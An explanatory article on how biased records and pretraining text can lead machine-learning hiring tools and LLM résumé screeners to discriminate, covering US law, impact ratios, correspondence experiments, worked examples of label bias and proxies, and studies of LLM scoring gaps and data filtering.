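# Biased training data and discrimination in AI hiring

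## Hiring software, protected groups and the meaning of discrimination

Employers use software to choose who hears about a vacancy, which applications a recruiter reads first and how an applicant appears on the recruiter's screen. Much of this software now relies on machine learning, which means it picks up patterns from examples, such as an employer's past hiring decisions or a very large body of text, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Those examples come from a labour market in which men and women often do different jobs and employers have treated applicants differently by race, age and disability. Critics argue that the software therefore repeats old discrimination on every application it processes, while defenders answer that human recruiters discriminate too.

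SHRM, a US human-resources association, surveyed 1,908 human-resources professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. About 27% said their organisations used AI in recruiting, more than in any other area of human resources. The share of applicants who encounter such software is probably higher, because larger organisations tend to receive more applicants and are more likely to use AI. Among the largest organisations, 60% used it somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of small ones.

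### One application, from advertisement to interview

Suppose a hospital group wants a billing clerk. Before anyone applies, an advertising platform picks which users see the vacancy, and a sourcing tool searches online profiles for people the recruiter might invite. This stage is hard to study because a woman who never sees the advertisement is not recorded as rejected.

Suppose she does see it and applies. Her résumé goes into an applicant tracking system, the database an employer uses to store applications and move them from stage to stage. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes such systems as collecting the documents and building a profile of each candidate. Newer tools add a large language model (LLM), a generative AI model that is trained to predict text and can read, score and write about applications. The LLM extracts her skills and past jobs so that the system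 can match them to the vacancy. This extraction, called résumé parsing, sorts the résumé's text into fields such as job title, employer and dates. If the parser misreads a date, every later stage uses the wrong date.

Next, the software ranks the applicants. A recruiter with 400 applications and time for 40 starts at the top of the list, so the applicant ranked 300th is in effect rejected without any person making that decision. Other employers have the software score each application and set a cut-off. Applicants who get through may then answer set questions on video or in a chat window, and software transcribes and marks the answers. Finally, an LLM may write the recruiter a short summary of each candidate. Roy and colleagues point out that even where recruiters keep the formal decision, the system can affect which applications get attention and how candidates come across before a human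 looks at them.

Most employers do not do all of this. The common uses in SHRM's survey were routine, such as parsing résumés, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. Matching candidates to jobs was among the more advanced uses.

### Three kinds of system

The software that ranks or scores can work in quite different ways, and "biased training data" means something different for each.

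One kind of hiring software is a predictor trained on the employer's own records. These are past applications, each labelled with the outcome to predict, such as "hired" or "rated highly". Training searches for the combination of résumé features that best reproduces the labels. The model then estimates each new applicant's probability of the same outcome. Amazon developed a recruiting tool that discriminated against graduates of women's colleges (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*). Attending a women's college is a proxy, meaning a feature that is not itself a protected trait but reveals one.

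**An embedding model that matches résumés to vacancies.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The system computes one for the vacancy and one for each résumé and compares them, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts. If the vacancy were (3, 4), a résumé at (6, 8) would score 1, the maximum, and a résumé at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings often contain thousands of numbers. Wilson and Caliskan simulated screening this way with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions, keeping the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. Such a system uses no employer's past decisions, so anything it has learned about men, women and accountancy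 comes from general text.

An employer or its software supplier can give an LLM a prompt with the job requirements and a résumé and ask for a verdict. Using four LLMs and 210 résumés for 14 jobs, Roy and colleagues compared six ways of asking: a yes or no, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a requirement-by-requirement assessment, a choice between two candidates and a ranked list. Scores generally separated better-qualified from worse-qualified résumés more reliably than a yes or no did. When the model had to choose between two candidates, the order of their résumés affected its choice. A researcher who finds a gap between groups with one form of question may therefore not find it with another.

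Developers train an LLM in two main phases, and the inequality could enter in either. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large body of existing writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely next time. Shown a job advertisement and a résumé, the resulting base model continues the document; it has no particular tendency to answer a recruiter's question. In post-training, also called alignment training, developers train the model further on curated examples and on ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and keeps to certain norms. Pretraining text reflects how people have written about careers, while post-training reflects what developers and raters think a good answer looks like, including on race and sex, so the two phases can have opposite effects on the model's answers.

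### What the law counts as discrimination

A protected group consists of people who share a trait, such as sex, race, disability or age, that employers may not legally use as a basis for discrimination. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that "sex" includes sexual orientation and gender identity. Other statutes cover disability, genetic information and age for people 40 and over. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces all these laws. Its 2022 guidance on AI disappeared in January 2025, when the Trump administration took office, but Wilson and Caliskan note that the statutes had not changed.

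US law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait, whether or not the employer dislikes the group. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) explains that an employer who estimates an applicant's productivity from their group's average typically commits disparate treatment, just as a prejudiced employer does. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice screens out one protected group more than others without sufficient job-related justification.

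Two EEOC cases from 2019, both cited by Kline and colleagues, show the difference between disparate impact and disparate treatment. The agency sued a trucking company, alleging that its physical abilities test had a disparate impact on women. It alleged disparate treatment by a retail chain after employees at two stores told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. The retail case also shows that the law on sex discrimination protects men as well as women. The law on race discrimination likewise protects people of all races. These protections matter when hiring software turns out to favour women or Black applicants.

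Hiring software can produce either disparate treatment or disparate impact. If changing an applicant's name from John to Joan lowers the score, that fits the definition of disparate treatment. If the software marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and more women than men have such gaps, the issue is disparate impact, and the dispute is over whether the gap is relevant to the job.

### The impact ratio, and why it proves little alone

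The usual measure of unequal outcomes is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8, such as this one, is a warning sign.

Suppose an employer requires billing clerks to have a billing certificate, which 60 of the male applicants and 40 of the female applicants hold. If the employer picks half of the certificate holders at random, it will select 30 men and 20 women on average, though every holder has the same chance. Whether the employer has discriminated then depends on whether a billing clerk really needs the certificate.

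The difference could also be due to luck. By a standard statistical test, if the employer had no preference, a difference this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. With 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the ratio is still 0.67 because it doesn't reflect sample size, but luck is no longer a serious explanation.

A ratio well above four-fifths does not rule out discrimination either. If the women who applied were better qualified than the men, equal selection rates would mean that the employer held the women to a higher standard. Small gaps also compound across stages. If women pass each of five successive stages at 95% of the men's rate, every stage is well above the four-fifths threshold, but women's overall selection rate is about 77% of the men's, which is below it.

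### Correspondence experiments and the human baseline

In a correspondence experiment, researchers submit applications from fictitious applicants and count the replies. The applications are matched except for a signal of group membership, usually a name. Because the researchers assign the names at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain a systematic gap in replies. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' rates of advancing to the next stage.

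The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known experiment in 2004. They answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under names such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker, others under names such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. The callback rates were 9.65% for white-sounding names and 6.45% for Black-sounding names, as reported in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), so résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reanalyzes 1,112 of the openings, each of which received two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names.

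Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. Starting in 2019, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large US companies. Each job was due to get four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. They also randomised other details, including age, clubs and education, and recorded whether the employer tried to make contact within 30 days. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for the other details.

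Later papers disagree about that number. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) quotes 2.1 points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) quotes 1.6 and describes it as the gap within employers and occupations. The original article supports 2.1 as the average race gap. Its main text uses 1.6 points for three other figures: the race gap for a single baseline applicant (a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on his résumé), an estimate of how much the race gap varies between firms, and the penalty for white applicants who listed an LGBTQ club. Comparing applicants within employers should not shrink the gap much either, since the Black and white names went to the same jobs in pairs. The half-point difference matters when someone compares a language model with human employers, because a model with a gap of 2.1 points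 looks worse than the employers if their gap is 1.6 and no different if it is 2.1.

These experiments also show that the impact ratio is a poor measure of disparate treatment. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, the same as that of the employer with the billing certificates, who treated every certificate holder alike. The larger experiment's rates give 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, even though the random assignment of names leaves little doubt that they caused the difference in callbacks.

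The fifth of firms with the largest race gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), graded 97 of the employers. The five with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the eleven with the best grade showed very small gaps. The average sex gap in the 2022 results was almost zero, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants over 40 had a contact rate 0.6 percentage points lower than younger applicants. The experiment provides no evidence on disability, but Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of correspondence experiments from 2005 to 2020 that found discrimination against disabled and older candidates at least as severe as that against ethnic minorities.

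The term "human baseline" is slightly loose, because the experiment measured employers together with whatever software they were running. Of the 108 companies, 83 ran their hiring sites through outside platforms, and such platforms often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues conclude that the platforms were not an important source of the differences between firms, and attribute 0.1% of the variation in race gaps to them. That figure appears to be a decimal error, since the standard deviations in the same article, 0.59 points across platforms and 1.85 across firms, imply about 10%. Their conclusion still mostly holds.

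The method has limits that remain when researchers use it to test models. It measures only the first reply, not the job offer, and the 2022 experiment covered only entry-level work. A name may suggest family background as well as race, although Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between individual names within the same race and sex. A researcher who puts an LLM in the employer's place can run tens of thousands of matched pairs cheaply, but the researcher also writes the prompt, and the model's answers don't affect whether anyone is hired.

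### The claim in four links

The claim that biased data makes hiring software discriminate joins four separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Records carry group patterns.** Researchers can check this directly, by counting who got hired in an employer's files or by measuring which occupations a body of training text associates with women, or with Black or disabled people.
2. **Training transfers those patterns to the model.** Theory can show how this would happen. To show that it did happen, someone has to vary the training and watch the result, for example by altering the labels or by comparing a base model with the same model after post-training. Attempts to remove the bias help as well, since a remedy that works says something about the cause.
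3. **The model then judges equal candidates unequally.** This is what correspondence experiments on models test. On their own they cannot identify the cause, because a gap might come from pretraining text, from post-training or from the wording of the prompt.
4. **People lose jobs as a result.** Only evidence from real use bears on this: selection rates at employers that run the software, experiments with recruiters who see its recommendations, and court cases such as the one against the software company Workday.

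The links between biased training data and lost jobs can fail separately. A model might learn a stereotype in pretraining but not apply it when scoring résumés, because post-training has suppressed or even reversed it. It might score older applicants lower in an experiment without keeping any of them from getting a job, because the recruiter ignores the score. Measuring the loss also requires comparing hiring outcomes with what would have happened without the software, when the same application would have gone to an employer that also called back some groups less often than others.

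## How a model trained on past hiring decisions learns to discriminate

The standard account of how training passes old inequalities on to software is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an essay in the *California Law Review*. It argues that a developer with no prejudice can build a discriminatory model, because the discrimination comes from the data and from ordinary technical choices about how to use it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) had already presented the argument to the EEOC in plainer language, and it gives most of the hiring examples. Barocas and Selbst accept that an employer could hide deliberate discrimination inside a model, but they doubt that many would, since employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer has little to gain from an expensive way of hiding it.

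### Labels that contain the managers' bias

A developer who wants software to find good candidates has to define "good" by something the employer has recorded, such as whether the person got the job, stayed for a year or earned a high rating. Barocas and Selbst point out that reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and that different definitions can affect protected groups differently. Hiring decisions are convenient because the employer has one for every applicant. But if managers treated men and women differently, the decisions used as training labels include that difference, and the training procedure has nothing to check them against. Performance ratings can have the same fault. If supervisors gave disabled employees lower ratings for equally good work, a model trained on the ratings will predict that disabled applicants perform worse.

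A hypothetical employer has records of 800 male and 200 female applicants, and half of each group can do the job. Its managers could tell who was able and hired nobody else, but they hired 60% of the able men and 40% of the able women. They therefore hired 240 men and 40 women, or 30% of the male applicants and 20% of the female applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.67.

The developer trains a model on these records, with ability and gender as inputs and "hired" as the label. Training penalises the distance between the model's score and the actual outcome, which is 1 for hired and 0 for not hired. If the penalty is the squared distance, the average penalty for giving every able woman a score of s is 0.4(1 − s)² + 0.6s², which is smallest at s = 0.4. The model's best scores are therefore 0.4 for an able woman and 0.6 for an able man, which accurately describe the rates at which the managers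 hired them.

The employer then advances everyone who scores above 0.5, which includes every able man and no able woman. The managers favoured men but still chose 40 women. The software with this cut-off excludes all able women because it gives the same score to every applicant with the same inputs. The result depends on the cut-off as well as the data, since at 0.35 every able applicant of either sex would advance. Ranking applicants by score instead doesn't help. If the employer has 280 places, as many as the managers filled, all of them go to men.

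### Proxies

A model can still discriminate after the developer deletes gender from the records, if other details indicate it. Suppose half of the women, regardless of ability, list a women's club on their résumés. The able applicants who list the club are all women, so the managers hired 40% of them. Among the able applicants who do not list it, the managers hired 240 of the 400 men and 20 of the 50 women, or 58% of the group. With the cut-off at 50%, the model advances all the able men and the 50 able women who do not list the club, and rejects the 50 able women who do.

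| Who decides | Men advanced, of 800 | Women advanced, of 200 | Impact ratio | Agreement with the managers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 240 | 40 | 0.67 | – |
| Model with gender | 400 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model with the club but not gender | 400 | 50 | 0.50 | 79% |
| Model with neither | 400 | 100 | 1.00 | 78% |

The model without gender advances ten more women than the managers hired, but only because it advances far more people. Its impact ratio is worse than the managers'. If the employer picked 280 people at random from the 450 the model advances, about 31 would be women, compared with the 40 the managers hired.

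Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with past outcomes that it did not train on. On this test, shown in the last column, the fairest model does worst, because the managers' bias is in the test records too. The differences are small, but a developer who chooses the most accurate model by this test will choose the one that rejects every able woman.

Deleting the club as well would solve the problem in this example, because nothing else in it indicates gender. Real résumés contain many clues to gender and race. Barocas and Selbst mention degrees from women's colleges, as in Amazon's case, and from historically Black colleges. A model can also infer gender or race by combining features that reveal little separately.

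Club membership has nothing to do with ability, but some proxies do predict something the employer legitimately wants. Barocas and Selbst treat these as a separate and harder problem. In their example, a company called Evolv built a tool to estimate which employees would soon quit and found that distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors. Because many American cities are racially segregated, this distance can also reveal race, so Evolv dropped it. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious rule for how strongly a feature must correlate with race before an employer should worry, or for how useful it must be to justify using it despite the correlation.

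"Big Data's Disparate Impact" argues that US law handles this kind of proxy badly. Courts differ on how strictly an employer must justify a practice that has a disparate impact, but federal guidelines accept statistical evidence that a selection procedure predicts important elements of job performance. Data mining finds such correlations, so the essay concludes that Title VII would appear to permit many of these models, even where the correlations reflect earlier discrimination. The hypothetical employer should have a weaker defence, because its model predicts what managers decided, and 79% agreement with them is not evidence that it predicts job performance.

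### Small samples and coarse information

Even fair labels can produce a biased model if the records include too few people from some groups. An employer that rarely recruited older workers has few records of older workers who did well. Barocas and Selbst consider the case in which those few have different credentials from the successful younger employees. Training reduces the total error across all records, so if 950 of 1,000 records belong to younger employees, fitting those records matters far more than fitting the other 50. The model will probably reward the younger employees' credentials and give little credit for those of the older employees, even if no manager ever marked an older employee down.

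Collecting more of the same data does not necessarily fix this. If the next 10,000 records have the same proportions, the model gets a better estimate for older employees, but a simple model that can learn only one pattern still fits the majority. A more flexible model could learn both patterns, given enough examples of each.

Discrimination can also arise when the information about applicants is too coarse. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, which may be a poor guide to skills. Suppose 40% of the able applicants from one group attended a college on the employer's list, and 20% from another. A rule that requires a listed college misses 60% of the able people in the first group and 80% in the second. The rule may work tolerably for the majority and still be nearly useless for finding able people in the other group. A work sample would find more of them,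 but it costs money, while the college's name is already on the résumé. Barocas and Selbst report that companies which looked for other evidence of skill, such as publicly available work, found good candidates they would have missed by relying on credentials, and that this helped some employers to diversify.

### Outcomes known only for the people who got in

Suppose the invented employer trains its model on job performance instead of hiring decisions. Job performance is a better definition of "good", but the employer has no performance data for the 160 able men and 60 able women its managers turned away. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed.

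In the example, the switch works well. The managers hired only able people, so if supervisors rate them fairly, men and women succeed at the same rate and gender does not help the model predict success. In practice, the way managers choose people can distort the model's estimates in either direction. If they hired only exceptional women, the women in the data will perform better than the average female applicant would, and the model will overestimate female applicants. If they hired almost no one from a group, the model has almost no data on how members of that group perform.

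In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) analysed 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm between 2016 and 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people were 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires, or fewer than 30 people.

Developers in this position have three common choices. They can train the model to predict whether a recruiter would interview someone, which gives every applicant a label but teaches the model to copy recruiters. They can train it to predict hiring and count everyone who never got an interview as a failure, which treats each rejection as correct. Or they can train it only on the people who had interviews. Li and colleagues chose the last, because the other two approaches confuse the recruiter's decision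 with whether it was a good one. They cite earlier work finding that the other two also tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

Researchers trained a conventional model on one firm's 2016–2017 interview records, then had it select as many later applicants for interviews as the recruiters had. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 9.4% under the recruiters to 4.2% under the model, while the share of women rose from 34% to 41%. Knowing that the data come from an unequal workplace is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether a model will help or hurt a particular group.

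Li and colleagues also built a model that deliberately seeks out unfamiliar candidates. It scores an applicant as

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The model's predictions are less certain for people whose features are rare in the training data, and it gives applicants a bonus for that uncertainty. If two applicants have the same predicted chance of being hired, it ranks the one it has less information about higher, and the outcome of that interview is added to the training data. With this model, 24.3% of interviewees would have been Black or Hispanic and 38% would have been women. The firm would have hired an estimated 27% of the model's interviewees, compared with 32% for the conventional model and 10% for the recruiters. The bonus shrinks as the model gets more data about a group, so the group keeps its larger share of interviews only if its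 members do well in them.

These are simulations on old records. Li and colleagues could not observe how applicants who were never interviewed would have done, so they inferred it from similar applicants who were interviewed. That inference would fail if recruiters had noticed something important that is missing from the data. The researchers could check for this because the firm had assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters had noticed such things, the applicants chosen by the strictest recruiters should have done better, but they did not.

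The comparison is strong evidence that the model's design matters, since both versions started from the same records. It is weaker evidence that missing outcomes caused the fall to 4.2%, because the label was still the firm's own hiring decision, and interviewers may have judged Black and Hispanic candidates more harshly than they deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of quality depends on managers' discretion.

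### How an LLM differs

An LLM that a recruiter asks to judge a résumé may never have been trained on hiring decisions, so the ways of learning to discriminate described so far apply to it only with some changes.

Pretraining usually penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If sentences about a nurse in the pretraining text continue with "she" nine times for every "he", a model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that gives "she" 0.9 and "he" 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.33. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the association, whether it reflects the profession's real composition or a writer's stereotype. The same pressure applies to associations with first names, career breaks, colleges, and the wording of references and performance reviews.

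When a recruiter asks a language model to score an applicant out of ten, the model predicts the score the same way it predicts any other text. It computes the probability of "7" or "8" from everything in the prompt, including the applicant's name. The procedure doesn't separate the name from the qualifications. If the model has learned to associate certain names with certain jobs or with warmer praise, the name can change the score.

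Because of the penalty, pretraining rewards learning such associations, and researchers can check whether the text contains them by counting. But it is an inference that these particular associations survive post-training and that the model draws on them when it judges a candidate.

Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) found in *FAIRE* that LLMs differ in which racial and gender groups they favor when assessing résumés. They changed names or activities on real résumés to suggest a race or gender, then had five LLMs score them. Average scores were all between 4 and 5. GPT-4o scored résumés with Asian cues 0.29 points higher than the originals, while Llama 3.3 70B scored them 0.36 points lower. When the models ranked a man's résumé against a woman's, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the man first in about 89% of comparisons, and GPT-4o mini put the woman first in 75%.

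So an LLM can treat groups differently without being trained on any "hired" label. But these models did not lean the same way, as models trained on broadly similar text probably would if stereotypes in that text passed straight through to the scores. Differences in post-training or in the undisclosed training text might explain this. The paired résumés in the ranking test also came from different originals, so differences between the résumés may explain some of that gap. All five models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how large such gaps are now.

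### When a biased record produces a less biased model

Software that learns to discriminate in these ways is not necessarily worse than the recruiters it replaces. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), the economist Bo Cowgill uses a simple theoretical model to argue that software can be better than recruiters even when it trains on their biased decisions, provided that those decisions were inconsistent enough.

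A recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. One is of a type the recruiter likes and would pass the interview with probability p₀. The other is of a type the recruiter dislikes but is the better candidate, and would pass with a higher probability, p₁. Because of mood, fatigue or some other irrelevant factor, the recruiter picks the disliked candidate a fraction q of the time, where q is at most one half. The records show only who received an offer, so they don't distinguish candidates who failed the interview from those who never had one.

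In these records the disliked type succeeds at a rate of q × p₁ and the liked type at (1 − q) × p₀. The software always picks the type with the higher recorded rate. It will pick the better candidate if

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose the candidate the recruiter likes passes 30% of the time and the disliked one passes 60% of the time. The software then favors the better candidate only if the recruiter picks the disliked type in more than one third of cases. If the recruiter does so in 40% of cases, the recorded rates are 0.24 for the disliked type and 0.18 for the liked type, and the software always picks the better candidate. If the recruiter picks the disliked type in only 20% of cases, the rates are 0.12 and 0.24, and the better candidate loses even the one-in-five chance they had with the recruiter, because the software never picks them.

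The recruiter's inconsistency is useful because it works as an accidental experiment. If a recruiter is perfectly consistent, the software can learn only the bias. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), an earlier version of the theory, concludes that experts' labels may make worse training data if the experts are too consistent.

Cowgill's threshold also explains why the invented employer gets such a bad result. If the two types are equally good, p₀ equals p₁ and the threshold is one half, which a biased recruiter never exceeds. With these labels, the recruiter's inconsistency helps people who are better than the favoured candidates, and the greater their advantage, the less inconsistency they need. It doesn't help people who are equally good, because the labels count applicants without interviews as failures. If the developer trains only on the people who had interviews,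 as Li and colleagues did, the recorded rates are p₀ and p₁ themselves, and the recruiter's inconsistency only has to supply enough examples.

Biased interviewers weaken the argument further. Suppose they credit the disliked type with fewer than half of its successes. Its recorded pass rate then falls from 60% to below 30%, and the software will prefer the other type even if the recruiter chose at random. In Cowgill's own extension of the theory, too, no amount of inconsistency in selection helps once bias in the outcomes passes a certain level.

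Cowgill tested a hiring model on about 40,000 applicants for software engineering jobs at one large company. The model, trained on past applications with a job offer as the label, picked out about 800 people with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. A random half of them automatically got an interview, while the others went through the usual human screening. Neither interviewers nor applicants knew about the experiment. Human screeners would have rejected roughly 30% of the people the model approved. When people in this group got interviews, 37% passed. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose, and that they were more productive once hired.

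The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. This result, from random assignment at a working employer, is evidence against the view that biased records always produce a more biased process. However, the 2020 text is a draft with placeholders where some comparison figures belong, and it covers one job in one location. An offer is also informative only if the interviewers were reasonably fair. Cowgill suspects that recruiters are inconsistent enough about things like college major for software to correct them, but that bias by race or gender may be too entrenched and consistent to correct this way.

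According to his theory, judging a model by its internal weights can be misleading. A model can mark applicants down for inexperience and still help them if the recruiters marked them down more.

### Whether software is easier to inspect than people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) concedes that models can reproduce past discrimination, but argues that discrimination ought to be easier to prove in a model than in a person. A manager accused of rejecting women can lie about the reason, or may not know it. With a model, an investigator can resubmit the same application with the gender changed, as many times as they like.

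"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that builds the screener from data. An investigator has to run the screener to learn how it behaves, because reading its code will not reveal this. The trainer's developers must choose an outcome to predict, a set of inputs and a sample of past cases, and a court could examine each of these choices. At the invented employer, an investigator with the files would see that the label was "hired", compare hiring rates among able men and women, and find the source of the disparity in an afternoon. With only the managers to examine, the same investigator would have 1,000 separate decisions and whatever explanations the managers offered.

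This holds only under conditions that the law does not automatically guarantee. Kleinberg and colleagues say that developers would have to store the training data and other components and make them available for examination and experiments. They warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Barocas and Selbst also expect the source of a disparity to be unusually hard to find and to explain to a court. The two positions are compatible because Kleinberg and colleagues describe an investigator with access to the files, while Barocas and Selbst describe an applicant who has only a rejection email.

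Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that a model should sometimes have information about a protected trait. Suppose high-school teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than their work deserves, and a college uses the letters to predict grades. A model without information about race will predict grades that are too low for Black students. A model with that information can learn that Black students earn better grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Information about race helps here because the bias is in an input and the grades are assumed to be fair, whereas information about gender did harm in the invented employer's records because the managers' bias was in the label. A developer therefore needs to know where the bias is to know whether deleting the trait will help. Using race to correct a score may also break the law, and Kleinberg and colleagues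 describe the legal position as not entirely clear.

Their argument applies better to a model built on an employer's own files than to an LLM. An employer that rents an LLM usually has no access to its training text, and a court cannot compare the objective "predict the next word" with the needs of a job. One can still test the LLM by changing one detail of an application and running it again to see whether the result changes.

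## What the training text says about who does which job

The news stories, company pages and biographies in an LLM's pretraining text can link some jobs with men and others with women, even though the people who wrote them were not deciding whom to hire. Researchers need access to the text before they can count these links.

### Where the text comes from

Most leading models learn partly from the same material. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) point out that the models' pretraining data usually include large public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) extracted 397,340 short professional biographies from that archive by searching for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title.

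Other companies collect vacancies and career profiles in bulk, so a cleaner who has never posted a profile is missing from their data. Bone and colleagues built test applications from a commercial collection of nearly 100 million profiles, mainly from LinkedIn, and more than 600 million job advertisements. They describe online labour data as heavily biased towards white-collar, college-educated work, so they used only 76 occupations that mostly require a bachelor's degree.

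Job advertisements can indicate gender without mentioning it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) summarise the research in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. In 2011, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay found that advertisements in male-dominated occupations used more words like "competitive" and "dominant", and that this wording made women less likely to feel they would belong. A 2024 analysis of about a million advertisements still found this difference in wording.

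Outsiders often cannot check what text a commercial model learned from. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found that developers' accounts of how they selected pretraining text were sometimes missing or too vague for others to reproduce the selection. The Allen Institute for AI, however, publishes the training text of its OLMo models, along with copies of the models from successive stages of training. Anyone can therefore compare how often women appear as engineers in that text and in what the models write. Much of the direct evidence comes from OLMo for this reason, and it may not hold for the models that employers rent.

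### Whose pages the filters remove

Developers discard much of a web crawl before training, often using a quality filter. This is a small classifier that learns to tell a sample of "good" text, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. It scores each page by how closely the page resembles the good sample, and developers drop low-scoring pages or include fewer of them.

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, some for quality and some for detecting English, on 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. They extracted the owners' occupations and locations from those pages. They then simulated removing roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and, separately, keeping only the top 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, every figure in this table would be close to 10%.

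| The filter's "good" text | Share removed when the lowest 10% go | Share kept when only the top 10% stay |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and web pages, as for GPT-3 | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% |
| Wikipedia only | Wedding planners 21%, dental assistants 20% | Sopranos 33%, conductors 32% |

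Much of this is due to subject matter, since a page about house inspections does not read like an encyclopaedia. Occupational prestige also had a small but statistically significant relationship with the scores, and the quality classifiers removed more pages from people in less prestigious jobs. Using trade jargon further raised the scores of people in favoured occupations, but left scores in the lowest-scoring occupations unchanged or lower.

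Location mattered most for the English detectors. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in two languages, but others were English pages that the detector misclassified because they contained product names or foreign place names. The filters did not show every suspected bias. They kept individuals' pages more often than those of organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

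Lucy and colleagues show that filtering leaves a model with much less writing by some kinds of worker than the web contains. This is the small-sample problem again, this time created by the developer. Their results do not show that filters remove more text by women or Black people, because the researchers deliberately did not record race or gender, which people rarely state on such pages. They also ran each filter separately, whereas developers combine several, and did not train a model on the remaining text.

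### Measuring an association

Researchers first measured these links in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that arithmetic on these embeddings could complete analogies. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The same arithmetic starting from "computer programmer" gave "homemaker".

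One striking analogy could be a fluke. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the word-embedding association test, which compares whole sets of words. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as two groups of occupations, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female words. Each target word w gets a score based on cosine similarity:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

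The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, divided by the spread of all the scores:

d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose X is "engineer" and "mechanic", and Y is "nurse" and "secretary". If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.38 to the male words and 0.24 to the female words, its score is the difference, 0.14. Suppose the other scores are 0.10 for "mechanic", −0.14 for "nurse" and −0.06 for "secretary". The averages are 0.12 for X and −0.10 for Y, a difference of 0.22. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so d is about 1.7. With sets of equal size, d cannot go above 2.

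Caliskan and colleagues found that male names lay closer to words about careers, and female names closer to words about family. Kitahara and Yamaguchi repeated the test in their 2026 audit of six small open-weight LLMs, using the 2017 lists of gender words, and found effect sizes (d) between 1.01 and 1.45.

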